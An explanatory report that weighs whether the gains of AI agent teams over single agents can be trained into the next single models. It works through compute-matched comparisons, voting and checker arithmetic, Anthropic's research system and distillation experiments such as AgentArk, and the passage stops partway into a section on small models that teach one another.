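# Whether the performance of AI agent teams predicts the next generation of single models

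## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that writes text in small pieces, called tokens. Developers can connect one to a web browser, a code interpreter or other tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They can also have several copies work on the same task, splitting it up or checking one another's answers, and such groups often score higher on tests than one copy does. Some people argue that this advantage is temporary because developers will train the group's way of working into a single model. If so, a group's result today shows roughly what one model will do alone after the next round of training.

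Different people hold different parts of this argument, and none of those named below defends all of it. Readers need some vocabulary to judge it.

### Agents, teams and scaffolds

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command to a tool and using the result to choose the next command, until the task is done. An *agent team*, or multi-agent system, is several agents, on the same or different models, that divide, repeat or check work on one task. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) represent a system as a graph, where the nodes are language-model agents and tools and the arrows are messages between them. A system with one language-model node is a single agent, and a system with more than one is a team. An agent that reviews its own work is drawn with an arrow from its node back to itself, so it still counts as a single agent, but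 having a second agent do the review makes the system a team.

Claude Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, is an everyday example of an agent team. If a user asks which of five countries pays the most generous heat pump subsidy, a lead agent plans the work and starts several search subagents, perhaps one per country. These search at the same time and report to the lead agent, which combines their findings, and a citations subagent handles the sources. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test and used 3.75 times as many tokens.

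A model's *scaffold* is the code and prompts around it that give it tools, memory, retries or other agents. Some authors call this a "harness". In Claude Research, the scaffold includes prompts that specify each subagent's role and how many subagents to start. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, one of which was a small team with a planner, an actor and a rater. GAIA is a set of questions for AI assistants that require tools and several steps. Changing only the scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

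A *bare model* is a model run as one agent with minimal scaffold. Some scaffold is always needed, because code has to run the loop, and the boundary between model and scaffold is getting harder to draw. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, expects that the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds, meaning programs in which a neural network calls itself repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol already has an "ultra" mode in which, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, the model starts subagents and gives each one part of the task. A score in that mode measures a team. Anyone who compares successive releases by name could mistake a team inside the product for a single model that no longer needs one.

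### Team gain and matched compute

The *team gain* is the team's score minus the score of a single agent using the same model. Gao and colleagues quote a typical case from the early literature. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, ChatGPT alone solved 52.2% of the problems, and a team of ChatGPT agents with separate roles (analyst, coder, tester) solved 68.2%, a team gain of 16 points.

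That number mixes two things, because teams also spend more. When Gao and colleagues counted tokens on MBPP, the single agent wrote about 96 per problem and the team about 532. To separate the effects one needs a comparison at *matched compute*, in which the single agent may spend as many tokens as the whole team. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes the general form: fix an expenditure and report every agent's score at that expenditure. The team gain then splits into two parts:

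team gain = (what one agent gains from the team's budget) + (what the team still adds at that budget)

In an invented example, one agent scores 50 at its usual budget and 62 when it may spend as much as the team, while the team scores 70. Of the team's 20-point gain, 12 points come from spending and 8 from teamwork. The split depends on the budget, and METR warns that a score at one fixed expenditure becomes less useful when agents keep improving at high expenditure.

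In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning model, o1, pointed out that running a model five times and keeping the best answer raises its score a lot without making the model any better. He readily believes that a consensus among models beats each of them individually, but he wants to know whether it beats one model that thinks for longer at the same cost.

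### Two ways to train the behaviour in

*Distillation* is training a model to reproduce the outputs or reasoning of another model or system, in this case a team of agents. Developers run the team on many problems with known answers, keep the transcripts that end in a correct answer, and adjust a single model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it assigns high probability to those transcripts.

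*Reinforcement learning*, or RL, trains a model without text from a teacher. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the interview transcript *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, published by The Transcript Desk, Dubois, who co-leads a training team at OpenAI, says the early reasoning models learned mainly from tasks where a program can test correctness, such as mathematics and coding competitions. The company has since extended the method to messier work.

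*Absorption* occurs when a single model, after training, can achieve the performance gain that a team provides. This can happen in two ways. Under distillation, the single model learns from the team's own record. Under RL, it may develop the same habits, such as checking its work, without any team involved, because they earn a higher score.

### The argument in steps

1. A team of agents on some model scores higher than one agent on the same model.
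2. Much of that gain comes from behaviour that one agent could show by itself, such as trying several approaches, looking for mistakes and spending longer on the problem.
3. Training can copy this behaviour into a single model, by distillation, by reinforcement learning or by both.
4. The next model therefore behaves this way without a team, and at lower cost.
5. So a team's score today is evidence about the next model's score alone.

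Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. A training method that works in a laboratory may not work as well at full scale, and a developer may not use it on the next model. The argument connects the two steps with a financial motive. A team costs several times as much to run as one agent, so a developer who can get the same answers from one agent saves money on every request.

*AgentArk*, by Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), is the clearest source for the claim that one model could show the behaviour and that training can put it there. They had agents debate problems and trained single models on the debates. They write that a team's gains come from computation at the time of use, which suggests that the gains can "possibly" be "shifted forward" into training. The trained models performed slightly below the full team on reasoning tasks without tools. The paper also cites two studies in which,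 on their reading, the agents' reasoning mattered more than how the agents were connected. If that is right, it considerably strengthens step 2, because a style of reasoning is easier to train into one model than a pattern of connections between agents.

The essayist Gwern described a related mechanism in a comment that Willison (2025) quoted. Every problem that o1 solves can become training data for its successor, once someone has cut the dead ends out of the transcript. Gwern was describing a long search by a single model. The same method would apply to a team's transcript, though a team's dead ends are scattered over several agents and may be harder to cut cleanly.

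Brown is the main source for the claim that better models make the scaffolding around them unnecessary. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and that much of what developers were building would be "washed away by scale". As a precedent, he cited the systems engineers built before there were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Those systems called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Once OpenAI had trained reasoning models, it was enough to ask one of them the same question without scaffolding. He added that in many ways the old scaffolding made results worse. This is one case, and Brown helped develop the reasoning models involved, but it fits the argument.

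He also comes closest to the final step. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) showed Stanford students a slide titled "Test-time compute is a window into the future". Test-time compute is the computing that a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to during training. He suggested that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year. His example on No Priors was a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, which an internal OpenAI model had disproved cheaply. Other people later got a disproof from GPT-5.5, an older, public model, with scaffolding and steering. Brown thinks that a general-purpose scaffold could have done it earlier, for between $1,000 and $100,000. But the people who steered GPT-5.5 already knew that a disproof existed, which made it much easier to find. Brown's claim is also about spending in general, and in his slides,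 agents working in parallel are one way to spend more, alongside longer chains of thought.

### How strong a claim

People who accept the argument can mean quite different things by it. Take a model that scores 50 alone and 70 as a team.

The most modest reading is that *some gains are absorbed*, meaning that training a single model on the team's work, or on the habits that made the team better, raises its performance somewhat above 50. This reading depends on little besides step 3, and one well-controlled training experiment could establish it.

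On a stronger reading, *most gains are absorbed within about one model generation*. The successor, working alone, would have to recover more than 10 of the 20 points by doing what the team did. This requires step 2 to hold for most of the gain and step 4 to happen on schedule, so testing it takes evidence from successive commercial models, not just from small models in a university laboratory.

The boldest claim is that *the team's score estimates the next bare model's score*, so that the successor alone lands near 70. This requires step 5 to hold numerically, which absorption does not guarantee. A successor also improves for reasons unrelated to teams, such as more data or a larger network. If it absorbs all 20 points and gains 10 more elsewhere, it scores 80, and the team's result was too low an estimate. The estimate can also be right by luck, with no absorption at all. On MBPP, the ChatGPT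 team scored 68.2%, and Gao and colleagues later measured Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model from Google, at 79.6% alone. The team's score was a lower bound on the newer model's score, but nothing in the comparison indicates that Google trained on any team's work, and a forecaster who had extended the trend in single-agent scores might have done as well.

### The rival view, and who needs an answer

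Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expects teams to persist because parallel work raises accuracy, saves time and uses memory better. But it expects developers to replace prompts that fix the agents' roles in advance by training models to start and coordinate copies of themselves as a task requires.

Brown partly holds this view himself. He told Latent Space that today's AIs are like cavemen, and that billions of them, cooperating and competing over a long time, could produce things far beyond what is possible today. So although he is the most quotable source for the claim that scaffolds will vanish, he does not think progress ends with a single model. The two positions are compatible if a scaffold is a script and a team is something more. In that case, a team's score today may predict the performance of the next team better than that of the next single model.

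Forecasters need to know how fast absorption is to decide which scores to extrapolate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for unoptimised agents and for the highest publicly reported scores. If absorption is fast, the highest reported scores are an early indication of what unoptimised agents will score. If it is slow, the two are different quantities and the gap between them will persist.

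The question also matters to those who set *risk thresholds*, the levels of capability or training compute at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. They rely on tests, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 which suggest that tests with modest compute limits understate what models can do in cyber tasks. Brown's slides put the usual budget of a safety evaluation below $100 and the amount a determined state could spend at $10 million. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a conference talk, Brown proposes that developers revise their safety frameworks to take such spending into account, and counts multi-agent methods among the ways to spend it. Whether an expensive team's result should also count as a warning about the next, cheaper model depends on how much of the five-step argument holds.

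## What a team of agents adds to one model

Step 2 of the argument is that much of a team's gain comes from behaviour that one agent could show by itself. Checking this requires knowing where the gain comes from, and there are at least six possible sources. A team uses more tokens. It makes several attempts, one of which may succeed. A second agent can catch the first agent's mistakes. Each agent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), so a team can go through more material than one agent could hold. Its members can specialise, with different instructions or tools. They can also work at the same time, which saves time even when it does not improve the answer.

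### Repeated attempts and how to choose among them

Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time, and five agents try it independently. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds about 83% of the time. The team scores 83% only if it has a way to pick out a correct answer, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Without such a checker, the agents might vote. On a yes/no question the majority is right only when at least three of the five are right, and the chance of that is

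10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

With the same five answers, the team is therefore right 83% of the time if a perfect checker chooses and 16% if the agents vote. The vote does worse than one agent's 30% because majority voting amplifies the agents' tendency to be right or wrong. If each agent were right 60% of the time, the vote would reach 68% and the perfect checker 99%. Voting does worst on yes/no questions, where all the wrong agents give the same answer. When wrong answers are spread over many possibilities, the right answer can win with 30% of the votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give the general rule that as a team of identical agents grows, its vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

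Most real checkers are imperfect, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what they are worth. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *t* the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the team submits a random answer from those the checker accepted, *N* attempts succeed with probability

(*tp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ), where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

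Here *s* is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the model that is right 30% of the time succeeds 69% of the time when it gets five attempts. More attempts can't raise the success rate above 79%, because about a fifth of the answers the checker accepts are wrong.

Experiments show the same gap between finding an answer and choosing it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests for the repairs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests on 56% of the issues, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, no test confirms an answer while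 the model is working. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best common method for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Why the textbook figure is too high

The 83% also assumes that the model has the same 30% chance of solving every task. If it instead solves half the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but five attempts with a perfect checker succeed on only 49% of tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves in general that the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is an upper bound, and that real performance falls below it whenever success rates differ from problem to problem.

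The shortfall can be large. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. From its measured success rates on each problem, Iyengar calculated that ten attempts would raise this to 61%, compared with 96% if all the problems were equally hard for the model. It almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, which extra attempts do little to change. Adding Gemma-7B, a model from another developer, helped less than one might hope because it got stuck on many of the same problems.

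Voting across many models can also miss correct answers that some of them give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

When a team succeeds by repeated attempts, the model can already produce the answer some of the time, and a developer can train on the successful attempts. This supports the absorption argument, but only for problems that at least one attempt solves, because the rest provide no successes to train on.

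### Extra tokens or teamwork

Agents that exchange messages use more tokens than the same number working separately, because each agent also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, therefore splits a team's gain over one quick answer into three parts. The first is the gain from a vote over as many independent answers as there are agents. The second is the further gain from a larger vote that uses as many tokens as the team did. The remainder is the gain from coordination, which can be negative.

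Discussion among agents lowered accuracy in data by Choi and colleagues, one of nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and test, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five agents scored 71.5%, and a simple vote over the answers the debaters gave before reading one another's scored 74.7%. The discussion therefore used extra tokens and lost about 3 points. Across the studies that allow both comparisons, teams beat a single quick answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they had no advantage over a vote among several answers. This proportion may not hold for the field as a whole, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits to begin with.

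When all agents start with the same prompt, discussion should in theory add little, because their messages cannot contain information about the answer that the prompt lacks. The messages can still help, since a model does not extract everything from a prompt in one pass, but this help comes from extra computation, which a single agent could also use. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can add something beyond extra computation: the agents hold different information, an outside check tends to reject wrong revisions, or the agents are different models whose mistakes are less similar.

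Fortuna and Bertalanič found a gain that looks like teamwork but probably comes from extra computation. They tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 and let the agents revise their answers after reading their teammates'. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, two rounds of revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one teammate and by 26.6 points with 29. If the teammates' ideas mattered much, 29 should have helped more than one. The prompt made agents give an answer before explaining it, so the revision rounds were probably their first real chance to reason. A single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points.

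### Checkers and specialists

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the simplest team as a pair of agents. One produces work, and the other checks it against stated criteria and returns it with specific complaints until it accepts the work or the pair reaches a limit on rounds. In programming, the second agent can write and run tests.

How well one agent can check another's work depends on the criteria it is given. A checker told only to judge whether the work is good tends to approve whatever it receives. The method also depends on checking being easier than producing, which may not be true of creative work, and the loop can repeat without progress if the first agent cannot act on the complaints. Adding more checkers does not easily fix these problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much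 information as two independent judges.

If the check is a test that a program runs, a single agent can run it too, which is why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's method gives any outside checker to both sides of a comparison. Only a second agent can offer a reading by a model that has not just spent thousands of tokens producing arguments for the answer.

Anthropic's example of specialised roles is a code review in which separate agents look at security, test coverage, style and architecture. Each agent needs different material, so much of the benefit comes from keeping that material separate. When agents read the same text and differ only in their instructions, a single agent could follow the instructions one after another.

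### Separate contexts and speed in Anthropic's research system

The case for a team is strongest when the material does not fit into one context window, and Anthropic designed the Claude Research feature for that situation. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature as of June 2025. The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and saved its plan to an outside memory, because the system cut off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. The search subagents, typically three to five at a time, ran on Claude Sonnet 4, each with its own context window. They sent back only condensed findings, and the lead agent then decided whether to search further.

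Getting the agents to divide the work took some effort. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent's instructions were vague, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent for simple fact-finding and more than ten for complex research.

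Anthropic's team of agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the internal research test. In Anthropic's example, the request was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. The 90.2% appears to be a relative improvement, but Anthropic gives neither the underlying scores nor the size of the test. The score could have risen from 40 to 76 points, for example, or from 10 to 19.

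Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Dividing 15 by 4 gives the factor of 3.75 between team and single agent that Epoch AI quotes. Both multiples describe typical use, and Anthropic does not report how many tokens the team used on the test where it won by 90.2%.

Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and that token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures describe differences between results on another test, so they do not mean that tokens produced 80% of the 90.2% gain. They do support Anthropic's explanation that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Anthropic published no result for a single agent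 with the team's token budget, so its data don't show how much of the gain came from extra tokens and how much from teamwork. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, which favours absorption in one respect.

Parallel work also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Part of the saving came from running subagents at the same time, and part came from letting each subagent make several tool calls at once, which a single agent can also do. Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that teams are poorly suited to work with many dependencies. Its 2026 guide adds that critical details often get lost after several handoffs through a lead agent.

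### One agent and five kinds of team at equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026), both at Stanford, ran the kind of matched comparison that Anthropic's account lacks, though on a different sort of task. They used questions that require a chain of several facts, taken from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections. The agents had no tools. Each system had a fixed limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, not for prompts or final answers. The four models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives accuracy averaged over all four models and both collections, at three of the six token limits.

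| System | How it works | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One pass with the whole budget | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | A planner sets ordered steps, agents take one each, and another agent combines the results | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | Agents solve independent subtasks side by side | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
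| Debate | Two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge picks the answer | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system can reason usefully, and most of the teams beat the single agent. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent has the best average. At 10,000 tokens it leads three of the teams by less than a point, but it usually stops well below the budget. With Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent and the ensemble both scored 26.3% at the highest budget, but the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens and the ensemble about 5,600.

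On MuSiQue, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with debate than as a plain single agent at every budget, for instance 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering, it reached 45.5%, so most of the difference came from getting the model to think for longer. The Gemini comparisons are also the least reliable, because Google's interface uses the requested budget only as a guide and reports token counts that do not match the visible reasoning. The researchers could therefore match only the budgets they requested. The accounting favours the teams in one respect, because it excludes the tokens that agents spend reading one another's messages.

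Tran and Kiela explain the result with an argument about information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that pass between the members of a team. The team writes its messages from the context, so *M* is a function of *C*, possibly with some randomness. A theorem called the data processing inequality then says that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

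where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. It follows that the best possible error rate from *C* is at least as low as the best possible one from *M*, because an agent that has *C* could always write the messages itself and then answer from them.

The theorem describes an ideal reader, and Tran and Kiela point out that real models use long or messy contexts badly. They tested this using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens, damaging the reasoning text before the model gave its final answer. On clean text, the single agent led the sequential team by 26.0% to 22.9%. With 30% of the words replaced by random ones, it still led by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words gave the team a lead of about one point. When words were deleted or up to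 30 irrelevant sentences were added, the single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest setting. The team's advantage is small, and it needs much heavier damage than a long conversation usually does to a context. The evidence also comes from only one model. The pattern fits the idea that a team helps when a single agent can no longer separate good material from bad.

The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has, and this limit matters more for systems like Claude Research. When subagents fetch web pages that the lead agent never sees, their messages are not a function of its context, and the inequality does not apply. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a team that had to pool scattered evidence that would easily have fitted into one context. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each held part of the evidence for a four-way choice. Their debate scored 18.2%,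 below the 25% expected from random guessing, and used about 23,600 tokens. One copy with all the evidence scored 92.5% with 777 tokens. Splitting the context helps when the material is too large for one window, but when it would fit, splitting can greatly reduce accuracy and use many more tokens.

### Which sources a single model could take over

Training can copy a behaviour only if one model could do it alone, so most answers in the two columns below agree. They differ for checking, where one agent can review its own work, but with its earlier reasoning still in view, and training would have to teach it to distrust that reasoning. In the first row, training can teach a model to spend more tokens or to need fewer, but the thinking that remains costs money on every request. These answers are judgements from the evidence above, and none of the studies trained a model on a team's work.

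| Source of gain | Does it need several agents at run time? | Could training copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | No, as long as the work fits in one context window | Largely: a model can learn to reason for longer or more efficiently |
| Several attempts and a choice among them | No: one model can retry, though attempts in the same context influence one another | Partly: training can make a rare success more common, but a vague task still lacks a reliable checker |
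| Checking by a second agent | Not if the check is a program; yes if the benefit comes from a reader without the first agent's reasoning | Partly, and most easily where the criteria are explicit |
| Separate contexts | Yes, when the material exceeds one window; notes in an outside memory are a partial substitute | Hardly: larger windows and better note-taking reduce the need |
| Specialised roles | No, if the roles differ only in their instructions; yes, if they need separate material | Largely for instructions; not for information that only one member holds |
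| Parallel speed | Yes, apart from simultaneous tool calls by one agent | No: a trained model may need fewer steps, but it still takes them in order |

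## Training one model on a team's work

The judgements above about what training could copy are based on how teams behave at run time. Several research groups have also tried distilling a team's work into a single model. This works like ordinary distillation, except that several agents write the text the student learns from.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such attempts by whether the teacher's knowledge ends up in a model's weights, in reusable material outside the model (such as saved instructions), or in the scaffold. Only the first is the kind of absorption the argument depends on, because the other two leave the model unchanged. AgentArk, by a different group, puts the knowledge into the model's weights and is the most detailed test of that approach.

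### From a debate to training data

In AgentArk, five copies of one model receive the same problem, and each writes its reasoning and an answer. In the next round, each copy reads what the other four wrote and may revise its own solution. The debate ends when the copies agree or after three rounds, and a sixth agent summarises the final answer. Luo and colleagues used three open models as debaters: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B, where the number gives the size in billions of weights. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, MetaMathQA (a large set of reworded maths problems) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams).

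A separate model then compares each agent's answer with the known one and discards the transcripts, called traces, of agents that got it wrong. Among the remaining traces, the method favours those in which an agent makes a mistake and then corrects it after reading the others' criticism. Distillation usually keeps only error-free solutions, but Luo and colleagues keep the mistakes because they hope the student will learn to notice and correct its own.

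The final collection holds about 342,000 problems and 2 million traces. The published counts come to six traces per problem for every teacher and dataset, which is what five debaters and a summariser would produce if the filter removed nothing. Qwen3-8B alone answers only about 60% of MedMCQA test questions correctly, so a working filter should have removed many traces. The paper does not explain why the counts match an unfiltered total.

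### Three ways to train the student

The first method trains the student to reproduce a trace and then the answer. For one problem, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

loss = −[ Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *r*, *x*) ]

Here *x* is the problem, *r* the trace, *r*ₜ its *t*-th token, *y* the right answer and *p* the probability that the student assigns. The logarithm is zero when the student gives the next token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. The loss is therefore small when the student would have generated much the same text itself.

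The second method gives the student up to three correct solutions to the same problem. A judge model picks solutions that differ in structure, for instance in the order of the steps, and the loss averages over them:

loss = −(1/*k*) Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *r*ᵢ, *x*)

where *k* is the number of solutions, *r*ᵢ the *i*-th of them and *y*ₜ the *t*-th token of the text the student has to produce.

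The third method uses reinforcement learning. It first trains a *process reward model*, a network that scores single steps of reasoning, to rate steps that agree with the debate's consensus above steps taken from other agents' traces. The student then writes a group of *G* solutions to a problem, and the reward model's score for each, *R*(*o*ᵢ), becomes an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*(*o*ᵢ) − *μ*) / *σ*

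where *μ* is the mean score in the group and *σ* the standard deviation. If four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then pushes the following quantity up:

(1/*G*) Σᵢ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ ) − *β* × *D*

The ratio *ρ*ᵢ measures how much more likely solution *i* has become since the last update. "Clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so with *ε* = 0.2 the student gains nothing by making the best solution more than 1.2 times as likely as before. *D* measures how far the student has drifted from a fixed reference model, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. The reward is for steps that resemble the consensus of a debate, a weaker signal than a test of whether each step is true.

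For a student with 8 billion weights, the first method took about 6 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the third took about 20 hours on eight of them. These figures don't include the computing time for the debates.

### What the students gained

Luo and colleagues ran 120 experiments on student models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They report that AgentArk improves a single agent by 4.8% and leaves it "only slightly worse" than a debating team. They do not say whether the 4.8% is relative or in percentage points. When the test came from the same dataset as the training problems, the average gain was 4–6% and the largest was 30%. On unfamiliar datasets, the average was 1–3% and the largest was 7%. The results on unfamiliar datasets matter more for forecasting a general-purpose successor, because its users will bring tasks from outside the training set.

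The meaning of "slightly worse than the team" depends on which model made up the team, and the paper's text doesn't name the model used in this baseline debate. The five students average 65% on GSM8K before training, so a gain of 4.8 points would put them near 70%. A debate among copies of Qwen3-32B is unlikely to score so low, since Qwen3-8B gets 88% by itself, so the baseline was probably a debate among copies of each student. If so, the students came close to their own team's score, but most of them did so after learning from a larger model.

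Some changes in behaviour were clearer than the changes in accuracy. Luo and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning. After training by the reinforcement learning route, the score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to 4.07, and the score for overall coherence rose from 1.88 to 3.96. Their worked example gives less support to the value of debate. Asked how many Easter eggs a child found, the untrained model reaches the right total, 27, then repeatedly doubts it because it has settled on 24 for no clear reason. The trained student adds up the eggs and stops. But in the debate shown beside it, all five agents got 27 at the first attempt, so the team had nothing to correct and the student could have learned the same from one good solution.

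### How much came from a stronger teacher

A student model that learns from debates among five copies of a larger model may improve because of the debate or because the larger model writes better solutions. Gemma-7B's GSM8K score rose from 51.1% to 75.3% after it learned from debates on MetaMathQA problems, but the debaters were copies of Qwen3-8B, which scores 88.2% alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that students from a different model family than the debaters benefit more from the transferred reasoning, though the gap in ability between the two models would explain the result just as well.

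AgentArk paired five students with three teachers. The pairing most directly relevant to absorption is the one in which the teacher and the student were the same model. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K debates. Before training, it was 88.17%.

| Training method | Teacher: five copies of Qwen3-8B | Teacher: five copies of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 87.11% | 86.73% |
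| Several diverse solutions | 86.43% | 87.11% |
| Reinforcement learning with step scores | 88.42% | 89.05% |

Training Qwen3-8B on its own team's work made it slightly worse with two methods and 0.25 points better with the third. That gain is about three of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test, which could easily be chance. Luo and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

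A model at 88% may have little left to gain on such easy problems, but MedMCQA leaves more room. Qwen3-8B started there at 59.65%, and reinforcement learning on debates among its own copies raised it to 59.81%. The same method with the larger teacher reached 63.12%. Training on the correct answers alone, without reasoning or debate, reached 63.02%, so debate added almost nothing on this test beyond what the model gained from the answers.

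Training on answers alone cannot always replace training on reasoning traces. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.17% to 81.35%, so on maths the student needs to see the reasoning. This comparison does not show whether a team has to write that reasoning.

Some of the paper's other findings also rest on very small differences. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reward model's size matters more than the student's, but in their comparison, replacing a reward model of 0.6 billion weights with one of 8 billion moved the larger student's average on GSM8K from 88.52% to 88.59% and left the smaller student's at 42.63%. Teams of 10 or 20 debaters helped the 8-billion-weight student a little and did not help the one with 0.6 billion.

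### The missing control

To measure absorption, an experimenter would have to use the same base model for the debaters and the student. A single agent should get as many tokens as the whole team to produce training data, and its traces should pass through the same filter. In the test, the trained student and the untrained model should have the same token budget, because a student that has learned to check its work may simply write more. AgentArk includes none of these matched comparisons, and Luo and colleagues do not report how many tokens the students used.

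In the invented example from earlier, one agent scored 50 at its usual budget and a team of its copies scored 70. Suppose a student trained on the team's traces scores 60, and an identical student trained on traces one agent produced on the team's budget scores 57. The first student has recovered half of the team's 20-point gain. Of the 10 points it gained, 7 came from trying many times and keeping what worked, so only 3 needed a team.

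AgentArk includes one comparison close to this, using *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from its own attempts without a team. Self-distillation raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.99%, compared with 1.62% for AgentArk's reinforcement learning, so about three fifths of the gain was available without a debate. The paper does not specify which student or teacher this comparison used, so the remaining two fifths could again reflect a larger teacher.

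### Small models that teach one another

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) trains a group of models without a larger teacher. Its system, POLIS, has four different models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights each. The models solve generated problems independently, and a solution is kept only if every other model accepts it. The group then ranks the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, stores the best in a shared memory, and trains each model on them. The cycle repeats with harder problems as the group improves.

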